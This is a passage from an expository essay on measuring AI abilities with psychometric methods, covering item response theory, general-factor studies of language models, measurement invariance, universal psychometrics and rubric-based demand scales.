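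In practice the difficulties are unknown too. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a common solution, due to the statistician Allan Birnbaum. We begin with a rough guess at each test-taker's ability, such as their number of right answers. Treating those guesses as correct, we estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question. We then treat these estimates as correct and estimate the abilities again, repeating both steps until the results barely change. The method rates a question as difficult if only the more able test-takers get it right.

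Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, give an invented example with five test-takers and five questions. Three of the test-takers get three questions right, so a simple count ranks them equally. Only one of the three answers the hardest question correctly, but the item response model ranks another of them first. The model's final score is each person's expected number of right answers, which is 3.46, 3.17 and 3.06 for the three.

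Cardoso and colleagues explain the order by consistency. Someone who can do a hard question should also be able to do the easier ones, so a right answer to the hard one counts for less if they missed easier ones. The order also fits the questions' discriminations, which add up to 4.21 for the winner's three right answers, against 3.98 for the person who solved the hardest question and 3.77 for the third. But the three-parameter model has to estimate 15 question parameters and five abilities from only 25 answers, so the ranking deserves little trust.

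If a test-taker gets everything right and the discriminations are all positive, there is no finite estimate of their ability, because a higher ability always makes those answers more probable. Software usually gets a finite estimate by assuming that extreme abilities are rare, but then the assumption determines the estimate. A perfect score therefore shows that a machine is more able than the test can measure, but not by how much.

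### Why "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning

The predictions of the two-parameter model depend only on the product $a(\theta - b)$. Suppose we multiply every ability and every difficulty by a positive number $k$, add a number $m$ to each, and divide every discrimination by $k$. The new product is

$$\frac{a}{k}\left[(k\theta + m) - (kb + m)\right] = a(\theta - b)$$

so every predicted chance of success is the same as before. A guessing floor makes no difference, because it stays outside the product. No set of answers, however large, could show that one of these scales was the right one.

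On the scale used so far, the test-taker of ability 2 looks twice as able as the test-taker of ability 1. If we multiply by 15 and add 100, as IQ scales do, their abilities become 115 and 130, and the second looks only 13 per cent more able. The question's difficulty becomes 100 and its discrimination 1/15, so their chances of answering it correctly are still 73 and 88 per cent. Temperature has the same problem. Water at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as water at 10 degrees, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

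The one-parameter model preserves more. All its discriminations are fixed at 1, so we can still shift the scale but can no longer stretch it. Differences in ability therefore have a definite meaning, in terms of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 73 per cent chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and an 88 per cent chance means about 7.4 to 1. In the one-parameter model, the natural logarithm of the odds is simply $\theta - b$. When we compare two test-takers on the same question, the difficulty cancels:

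$$(\theta_2 - b) - (\theta_1 - b) = \theta_2 - \theta_1$$

One extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. On a question of difficulty 5, the same two test-takers have chances of only 1.8 and 4.7 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 3, but the ratio of their odds stays the same.

This does allow "twice as able" to mean having twice the odds of answering each question correctly, which corresponds to a difference in ability of 0.69 anywhere on the scale. But someone else could reasonably define the phrase differently. A steady rise in $\theta$ is an exponential rise in the odds, which matters for claims about explosive growth.

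If questions differ in discrimination, a unit of ability loses even this meaning, because it multiplies the odds by a different amount on each question and reduces them when discrimination is negative. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted the two-parameter model to a set of Atari games and found discriminations from −0.64 to 58. Some of the largest values probably result from a small sample, since the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep for a game that perfectly separates the stronger agents from the weaker ones. Still, the one-parameter model seems to describe results like these poorly.

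Item response theory can place people and machines on one scale only if both groups answer some of the same questions, and those questions work in the same way for both. If the groups answered completely different questions, we could add 10 to the ability of every machine and to the difficulty of every question the machines answered, and all the predictions would stay the same.

### Classifiers and game-playing agents

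Researchers apply IRT to AI by treating a system as the test-taker and a task as the question. Cardoso and colleagues studied classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Their benchmark contained 72 datasets, and each example in a dataset served as a question. They found that only 15 per cent of the datasets were really challenging, and that half of the datasets were enough to compare the classifiers about as well as the full set.

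They estimated abilities separately on each dataset, then combined the results with a rating system like those used in chess. On each dataset, a classifier was counted as beating every other classifier with a lower ability. This is a sensible way to handle differences in scale, because an ability of 1 may not mean the same thing on two datasets, but the order within a dataset does not depend on the units.

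Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo collected published results for about 40 techniques on 49 Atari games. They counted a result as a success if it at least matched a human score. All the techniques failed on seven games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*, and succeeded on one, *Krull*. These eight games did not help separate the techniques, so the researchers left them out. They also analysed 23 agents from a 2015 competition in which programs played games that their developers had not seen.

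Discrimination was positive for most games, as expected, but negative for 4 of the remaining 41 Atari games and 6 of 154 game variants from the competition. More able agents failed at these games more often than less able ones.

One of these games was *Tennis*. Winning any points takes fairly elaborate play, but an agent can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest this may be why weak agents did relatively well. They also list *Tennis* as the most difficult of the Atari games, with a difficulty of 8.22. I think that label is misleading. With the fitted discrimination of −0.13, the formula gives an agent of ability 0 a 74 per cent chance of success. When discrimination is negative, the chance of success falls as ability rises, so a high $b$ no longer means that the game is hard.

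Cardoso and colleagues treat negative discrimination as a warning that a question may be faulty, and report that testers usually discard such questions. The answer key may be wrong, for instance, so that the best systems lose marks for correct answers. But a sound question can also have negative discrimination if it needs some ability that the otherwise stronger systems lack. If testers discard all of these questions too, the rest will fit a single ability better than the original test did, and the systems will look more uniform than they are. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo are more cautious and say the choice depends on the test's purpose.

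The estimated abilities ranked the game-playing agents almost exactly as their average scores did. So the analysis revealed more about the games than about the agents. IRT would make more difference if the agents had played different sets of games, because their average scores would not be comparable.

### How the tested population affects the scale

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that all their estimates depend on the set of agents and the set of games, and may change if either does. One reason is that the data don't fix a zero point or a unit, so by convention software commonly sets the average ability of the tested group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If a dozen much stronger systems join the group, an unchanged older system may fall from 0 to −1. The question difficulties fall with it, so its chance of answering each question correctly stays the same.

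The other reason is more serious, because the population can change what a question measures. An arithmetic problem written in English mostly measures arithmetic ability among fluent readers, but among good mathematicians who are still learning English, it mostly measures reading ability. Its difficulty and discrimination would differ between the groups, and no change of units would make the two sets of numbers agree.

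It is also unclear what population a language model belongs to. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives three reasons to doubt that language models form a population in the way people do. Companies may release only models that did well in internal tests. The set of models changes much faster than human populations do. Models also have measurable design features, above all size, that strongly affect their results on most tasks, and people have no equivalent features.

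Item difficulties estimated from one year's models may be a poor guide to how hard the same items are for the next year's models. Universal psychometrics is meant to avoid this problem by defining difficulty without reference to any population of test-takers.

### Predicting the scores of language models

Kearns describes a method by Ruan and colleagues that applies a very similar curve to language models. They took the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and reduced them to three numbers per model, which they called a capability vector. They then predicted a model's score on another benchmark from this vector. With only one capability, $s$, the formula would be

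$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta s + \alpha)}}$$

which is the two-parameter IRT model in different notation. Here $\beta$ is the discrimination and $-\alpha/\beta$ is the difficulty. The "question" is a whole benchmark, and the curve predicts the share of its tasks that the model gets right.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. The predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter count or training compute. They worked even for some tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size.

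Kearns thinks this method has two weaknesses. The first of the three numbers, which accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores, largely reflects model size. The method also treats every benchmark score as exact, so it fits the errors too. In Kearns's alternative, size affects a model's capabilities, and the capabilities affect its scores with some measurement error. On a large public collection of results, this version predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately.

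### The g factor

IRT in its basic form assumes one ability. Factor analysis addresses whether one is enough, starting from the correlations between different tests.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is very well established. Spearman proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between two tests is 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and that the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

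To see what such a percentage means, suppose that five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. We want to replace the five scores with a single weighted total that preserves as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. The best total, called the first principal component, preserves

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 60\%$$

of it. With 12 tests and the same correlation, the share is 54 per cent. If the tests were completely unrelated, it would be only 20 per cent with five tests and 8 per cent with 12. So the share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate, and comparisons between studies need some care.

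A large first component does not prove that a single cause produces the correlations. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. In 1916 the statistician Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that the mind has many small elements and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 independent elements of equal importance, and each test uses 50 chosen at random. Two tests will share 25 elements on average, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This is close to the human figure, even though no element is general.

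*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Everyone can accept that the pattern exists, but psychological g is a theory about how minds work, and people who accept Thomson's explanation reject it.

### Factor studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and *language modelling*, meaning the ability to predict the next piece of a text.

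The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers had expected with so few models. It scored 0.70 on a standard index, while psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same three groups, which makes the result more credible.

Burnell and colleagues' most interesting finding is that models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). An improvement in one ability can therefore accompany a decline in another, which would be impossible if all the scores depended on one quantity. But this is a slightly special case, because instruction tuning is meant to move a model away from predicting ordinary text.

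Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests, which covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, had an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, well above the usual human figure.

They suggest several reasons for the difference. Language models don't get tired or distracted, and many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so the scores contain less random error than human scores. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, since none involved spatial reasoning. On tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. That is still higher than in people, even on purely verbal tests, where it is between 0.55 and 0.60.

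Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had results on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Across those 19 models, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Part of this reflects progress over time, since later models do better than early ones on all the benchmarks. When Krakauer removed that trend by comparing each model with what was typical for its release date, the share was 77 per cent, which means that some models are better all round than others of the same age.

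The paper's title refers to a later decline in the share of variation that the first component explains. On four benchmarks, that share was 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from mid-2024, and 64 per cent among four models released after that. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, with reasoning models increasingly outperforming the rest on some tasks.

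This evidence is weak. Four models are far too few, as Krakauer acknowledges, and even unrelated scores would produce a large first component in a sample that small. A simpler explanation for the decline is that recent models all score near the top of the older benchmarks, and correlations are unreliable when scores barely differ. When Krakauer kept the earlier models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, the share never fell below 90 per cent.

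Krakauer also argues for specialization on the grounds that most of the correlations become negative, with an average of −0.24, once the first component is removed. But removing the component makes this almost inevitable. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the general score, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal spread, this makes the average correlation exactly −1/4. The average is therefore no evidence of specialization, although the two pairs that stay strongly positive (competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming) may still mean something.

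Together, these studies are strong evidence that current language models have a psychometric *g*, probably a stronger one than people have. Its cause is much less clear. Kearns suspects that larger models trained on more text are better at everything, but in Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters explained only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. The amount and quality of training data could explain some of the rest, but Ilić and Gignac lacked the information to check.

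They also leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or only *achievement*, meaning the results of training on similar material. To settle this, they would need tests that are new to the models.

### Do human and machine scores measure the same thing?

If a person and a machine get the same score on a reasoning test, it is tempting to conclude that they are equally good at reasoning. This requires *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test relates to the same ability in the same way in both populations. In terms of IRT, a person and a machine of equal ability must have the same chance of success on every question:

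$$P(\text{right} \mid \theta,\ \text{person}) = P(\text{right} \mid \theta,\ \text{machine})$$

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for machines. A person of ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of getting it right, and a machine of ability 1 has a 27 per cent chance. If another question has the reverse pattern, the two differences cancel, and the problem can't be detected from the total score.

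To test for invariance, a researcher would give the same questions to many people and many machines, estimate each question's difficulty separately for the two groups, and check whether the estimates agree. Before comparing them, the researcher has to align the two scales, usually with *anchor* questions assumed to work the same way for everyone. That assumption is easy to defend for two groups of schoolchildren, but it is much harder to think of a question that certainly has the same difficulty for a child and a language model.

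The test also cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally. If every question were two units harder for machines for some irrelevant reason, such as its format, the results would be the same as if the machines had two units less ability. This ambiguity again comes from the freedom to shift the scale, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

None of the factor studies tested for invariance between people and machines. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Krakauer analysed scores only from language models and compared the overall pattern with what other researchers had found in people on different tests. This comparison can show at most whether abilities group together similarly, which is a much weaker condition than invariance.

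Even on that condition the evidence is mixed. Ilić and Gignac first tried a model with four groups of abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, but it failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A simpler model, with a general factor and one additional factor that combined reading with factual knowledge, fitted well. This departs less from the human pattern than it seems, since reading and knowledge are also very hard to separate in people. They correlated at 0.91 in one study of 6,701 schoolchildren. Mathematics was the best single indicator of the general factor in the language models, as arithmetic has been in several human studies.

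There is also reason to expect invariance to fail on particular questions. On the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 and human participants had similar accuracy, but o3 more often relied on features of the digits that people never saw. Kearns cites several studies in which small changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly affected language models' scores. Most people who can solve an arithmetic problem can still solve it when the names are changed.

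Someone who only wants to make predictions may not care whether the inferred ability causes the answers. A price index is useful even though it only summarizes the prices of thousands of goods and doesn't cause them. Krakauer reports that some psychologists view human *g* the same way, as an index that summarizes a system without being one of its parts. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of strong language models without a theory of what the capabilities were.

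I find this reply convincing as long as the predictions are about the same kind of system that supplied the data. If language models that do well on mathematics also tend to do well on programming, a new model's mathematics score is useful evidence about its programming, whatever the cause. People with high scores on reasoning tests are often good at running a company or talking a guard into opening a door, but this doesn't show that a high-scoring machine would be, because the correlation may not hold among machines. We could check by testing many machines on those tasks as well.

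## Universal psychometrics: scales for any cognitive system

Item response theory's estimates depend on who takes the test, which is a problem for AI because new systems keep replacing old ones. In *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals*, Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2012) proposed *universal psychometrics*, a discipline for subjects that don't form a stable population. They call these subjects the "machine kingdom", which includes any individual or group, whether artificial, biological or a mixture of the two. An octopus, an ant colony, a chess program and a person with a calculator would all count.

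Chollet uses people as the standard of comparison, whereas universal psychometrics is an attempt to avoid a human baseline. In *Mammals, machines and mind games*, published in The Conversation, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ask how to measure subjects as different as children and adult dogs without such a baseline. They propose defining tasks mathematically and deriving each task's difficulty from the task itself.

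### One task, many interfaces

In universal psychometrics, the tester first defines an ability as a set of information-processing tasks with a scoring rule, then decides how to present the tasks to a particular subject. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) call the means of presentation the *interface*. A universal test is a single task with a different interface for each kind of subject.

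The case of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, illustrates the importance of the interface. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Her intelligence was the same before and after this discovery, but only a test that accepted blinks as answers could have measured it.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo hold that a fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task. This rule is necessary but probably not sufficient. In the ConceptARC experiments, the coloured grids and the digit grids contained the same information, yet some models based their rules on the digits. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise part of the problem, noting that translating between formats can take computation and that a fair interface therefore needs further constraints.

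They also conclude that a more universal test has to take a subject's best result over many configurations, such as different speeds and resolutions, because a poor result may only reflect a poor set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, this principle favours GPT-6 Astra's score in its provider's harness, which added memory but no advice about the games, over its much lower score in the standard harness.

*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) argues against giving machines the IQ tests designed for humans. It replies to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers to do this. Its main evidence is a very small program that Dowe and a colleague, Sanghi, wrote in 2003. The program scored fairly well on many IQ tests, but nobody would call it intelligent.

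### Difficulty without test-takers

Hernández-Orallo had already built a test in the late 1990s, the C-test, whose difficulties came from a formula. It asks for the next letter in a series. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give these two examples:

- a, d, g, j, … (difficulty 9; the answer is m)
- a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (difficulty 12; the answer is g)

The first series skips two letters each time. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards (a, c, e).

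The difficulty figures come from a variant of algorithmic complexity by Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log t(p, x) \,\}$$

Here $t(p, x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to produce $x$. Unlike ordinary algorithmic complexity, $Kt$ is computable, because the time term rules out programs that run for too long. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is good evidence that a formula can capture much of what people find difficult without using anyone's answers. But specialised programs can also do reasonably well on such problems, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test covers only part of intelligence.

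### The anytime intelligence test

Their next step was a test in which the subject acts and receives rewards. They started from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which is a definition, not a practical test. Sampling environments by its weights would not help much, because about 16 very simple environments would have about 95 per cent of the total weight.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restrict the environments in two ways. An environment must be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that at every point the agent's choices can still affect its reward. This excludes dead ends and environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does. It must also be *balanced*, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and random behaviour earns zero on average. Negative rewards need not be punishments. For example, an ape might receive nothing for a reward below −1/3, two pieces of fruit for a reward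 above 1/3, and one piece for anything in between.

One of their examples is a grid of 9 by 9 cells, on which two objects called Good and Evil each repeat a fixed pattern of moves. The agent can move one cell at a time or stay where it is. At distances $d_G$ from Good and $d_E$ from Evil, its reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{d_G + 1} - \frac{1}{d_E + 1}$$

If the agent shares a cell with Good while Evil is five cells away, the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. An agent that works out Good's pattern can follow Good around the grid. Longer patterns make the environment more complex.

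The test then works as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time allowed to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment at about that level that the agent has not met before. If none is left, raise the level by 1.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Multiply the level by one plus half the reward. At level 10, a reward of 0.6 raises the level to 13, and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8.
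5. Increase the time allowed by half, and return to step 2.

The tester can stop at any point, which is why the test is called "anytime". The score is the average reward over all the environments used so far, and it becomes more reliable as the test continues.

The first environment in the test lasts one microsecond because the tester does not know whether the subject is a fast program or a slow animal. This puts slow subjects at a disadvantage. A test of just under three minutes has about 45 environments, and the first 35 last less than a second each. A person who needs a second to react would get nothing from those 35, so even perfect rewards in the other ten would give a score of 10/45, or about 0.22. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters more in a short test, and they offer a second version that limits the number of moves instead of the time.

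They also had to stop agents from exploiting the averaging. An agent could act at random until it got lucky, then stop to keep its good average. They therefore ignore more of an agent's moves the longer it has been idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, only the first move counts.

The score is an average reward, but it also reflects how complex the environments became, because each reward changes the level. If the rewards are small and step 2 never has to raise the level, the score after $N$ environments is roughly

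$$\text{score} \approx \frac{2 \ln(\text{final level})}{N}$$

After 45 environments, an agent that ends at level 20 scores about 0.13, and one that ends at level 400 scores about 0.27. Because a level 20 times as high only roughly doubles the score, judging how far one system is ahead of another requires the levels as well as the scores.

The table compares the test with Legg and Hutter's measure.

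| | Universal intelligence | Anytime test |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | An agent acts and receives rewards | The same |
| Environments | All computable ones with limited total reward | A sample of balanced, reward-sensitive ones |
| Complexity | Length of the shortest program | Length plus the logarithm of the slowest response time |
| Emphasis | Simple environments weigh most | The level adapts to the agent |
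| Time | Ignored | Limited, with the limit growing |

The test still depends on the choice of reference machine, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the dependence to shrink as the test gets longer. They also acknowledge that a complex environment is not always difficult, because its difficult part may appear only after a particular sequence of moves that most agents never make.

The reverse can also happen. Go has short rules but is very hard to play well. They reply that learning a game's rules is different from mastering the game, and that description length applies to the rules. That seems right, but it means this measure of complexity can badly underestimate how much skill an environment requires.

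Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report a trial of a simplified, non-adaptive prototype on people and on standard learning algorithms. People did not clearly outperform the algorithms. Possible explanations included that the patterns were too simple and that the environments contained no social behaviour. They concluded that the prototype could still be a universal test, but that it did not measure intelligence properly. They may well be right, but the conclusion is awkward for a programme that wants to avoid a human baseline, because the main sign of a problem was that people had not clearly outperformed the algorithms.

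### Capability and generality

A single score also does not show whether a system's successes are spread evenly. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single score with two numbers. *Capability* measures how much difficulty a system can handle, and *generality* measures how consistently it succeeds up to that level of difficulty.

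Suppose we plot a system's success rate $\psi(h)$ against difficulty $h$. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

For generality, we first calculate the *spread*, which is small when the successes are concentrated on the easiest tasks:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\, \psi(h)\, dh \; - \; \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. Here are three systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10:

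- System A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it.
- System B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10.
- System C fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything from 5 to 10.

All three have a capability of 5. For A, the integral in the spread formula is 12.5, so the spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ and generality is infinite. For B, the integral is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ and generality is 0.2. For C, the integral is 37.5, so the spread is about 7.1 and generality is about 0.14. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, on which A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1.

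If we know how difficult a task is, we can predict exactly whether A will solve it, but for B our prediction is no better than a coin toss. B might be excellent at mathematics and hopeless at languages, or it might be unreliable at everything. We can't tell which from the two numbers. High generality also doesn't imply a wide range of subjects, because a calculator could have perfect generality on a test made up only of sums.

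A, B and C have equal capability only on this scale of difficulty. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles the work needed to solve a task, and we measure difficulty by the amount of work instead. A solves everything up to 32 units of work, so its capability is 32. B solves half of everything up to 1,024 units, so its capability is 512. We could defend either scale, and neither depends on a population of test-takers, but A and B are equal on the first and B is 16 times as capable on the second. The order is sure to hold on both scales only if one system's success rate is at least as high as the other's at every difficulty.

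Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the two measures to 13 sets of results from people, other animals and machines. In one set, 496 people solved mazes whose difficulty depended on features such as size. Their average normalised generality was only 0.31, and 13 per cent had negative generality, meaning they tended to fail the easier mazes. Factor analysis found no dominant factor in the maze results, but some individuals were very general. A general factor describes a group, so it cannot show how general a particular person is.

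On letter series, two simple programs that looked for regular steps in the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series with such steps but missed easy series with other patterns. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques did consistently well on the easiest pictures, but none of the six neural networks did.

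The results also bear on Spearman's "law of diminishing returns", the hypothesis that general intelligence is less pronounced in more able groups. If the same were true of individual generality, it would fall as capability rises. It fell clearly in only one of the 13 sets, in which 419 programs classified irises. The correlation between capability and generality there was −0.32, but it changed to 0.11 under a second definition of difficulty.

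This sensitivity to definitions also affects how low generality is interpreted. Ten rats had to remember up to 72 smells, and the number of smells predicted their success poorly. Their average generality was 0.28. The rats may have been inconsistent, or the number of smells may not measure how hard the task is for a rat. A machine that finds different tasks difficult than people do could likewise appear to lack generality only because the scale does not suit it.

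Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no intrinsic measure of difficulty for seven of the 13 sets, including chess and all the video games, and had to derive one from results. For six of the seven, they used the results of the subjects they were comparing, so those difficulty measures depend on the population, as estimates in item response theory do.

### Eighteen scales for language models

No simple formula gives the difficulty of a question about contract law or a friend's motives. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses written rubrics instead. Each of its 18 rubrics describes increasing levels of one kind of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge.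 The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

The rubric for the amount of work addresses a common trick in test design, which is to combine several easy tasks into one harder question. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right because there are more chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. A question's 18 levels form its *demand profile*. For instance, the classic puzzle of where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

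Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out an ability profile for each. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they plot its success rate against the level of natural science the questions demand. At level 3, they include only questions where no other demand exceeds 3, so that failures are less likely to have some other cause. They fit a falling curve to the results, and the model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

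By this method, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40 per cent, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability either.

The profiles can explain particular failures. Suppose a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. The profile also suggests that improving the second ability or reducing the second demand would help.

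Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better at logic and quantitative problems, as expected, and also at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that last ability. The demand profiles showed that some benchmarks measure more than their designers claimed. For example, a set of civil service examination questions intended to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

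### How well the scales predict success

Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical predictor for each model to predict whether that model will answer a given question correctly. Its inputs are the question's 18 demand levels and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. They compare it with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a language model fine-tuned for this task, and the other uses *word embeddings*, which represent words as lists of numbers.

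The table shows how well each method distinguishes successes from failures. Each figure is the chance that the method rated a randomly chosen question the model got right as a more likely success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions predicted | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
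|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand levels are no more accurate than the fine-tuned model's, but they take much less computation. Training with demand levels took 4 seconds on a laptop processor for each model tested, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. Predictions from the demand levels are more accurate on unfamiliar material, where predictions are most useful.

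Performance still drops on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to gaps in their set of questions. They expect wider coverage to eliminate the drops, but have not yet shown that it does.

These figures support the demand levels more than the ability profiles, because the predictor learns from each model's past answers and never uses the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues say that comparing abilities with demands can also predict success, but that a trained predictor is the better option.

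### Criticisms of the general scales

One concern is that a language model, GPT-4o, judged the difficulty of questions for language models. To check its judgements, five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, a figure Zhou and colleagues call an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a judge who rated every question one level too high would still have a perfect rank correlation. The check also involved only five people, who could have the same blind spots as GPT-4o.

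GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. This is probably not because GPT-4o rated questions by how hard it found them itself, since its results were also the easiest to predict with the two methods that ignored its ratings.

A more serious problem is that the test has few questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest models still answer many of those correctly. To make every curve fall eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. This has little effect on a weak model whose success rate has already collapsed by level 4, but if a model is still succeeding at level 5, its estimated ability depends partly on the artificial point. Zhou and colleagues propose writing harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 and above, so that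 existing scores would keep their meaning.

They also describe the levels as a *ratio scale*, on which an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2. The agreement between raters shows that people can recognise level 4, but not that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2.

The 18 categories come from research on people, animals and AI, and Zhou and colleagues chose them partly because people can understand them. That makes the explanations readable, but machines' abilities may not divide into the same categories. The category for forming concepts and abstractions correlates strongly with several others, so a low score on it may reflect a different weakness. Six of the 18 categories predict success about as well as the full set, so the accuracy of the predictions is not good evidence that machines have 18 distinct abilities.

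### The dispute with Chollet

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence because he thinks every mind is specialised for some range of problems. The founders of universal psychometrics think a test built around people will misjudge everything else. Part of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "absolute", which can mean that a score does not depend on who else took the test, or that it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks.

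Universal psychometrics has made good progress towards scores that do not depend on other test-takers. The C-test's difficulty levels came from a formula, yet they matched what people found hard, and a model's ability profile stays the same when other models are added to the study. These difficulty scales can also, in principle, be extended for as long as someone can write harder questions, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives a machine almost no extra credit for doing better than the human standard.

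Chollet is right that no score is independent of the choice of tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had to choose a reference machine and a class of environments. Zhou and colleagues chose categories that people would understand, and they based their measure of how much work a question involves on how long a competent person would need. Their use of 18 scales also brings them closer to Chollet's position, since a profile does not reduce intelligence to one number.

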